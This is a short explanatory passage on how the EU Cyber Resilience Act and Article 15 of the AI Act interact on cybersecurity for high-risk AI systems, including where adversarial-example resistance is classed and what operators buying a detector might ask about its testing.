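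Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions already counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 regulation repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact. ISO treats resistance to adversarial examples as part of robustness, but the Commission's summary lists them under cybersecurity, so a provider might satisfy this part of Article 15 through a general product-security assessment. An operator who buys such a detector should still ask for its robust accuracy, the attacks used and the date of the test.
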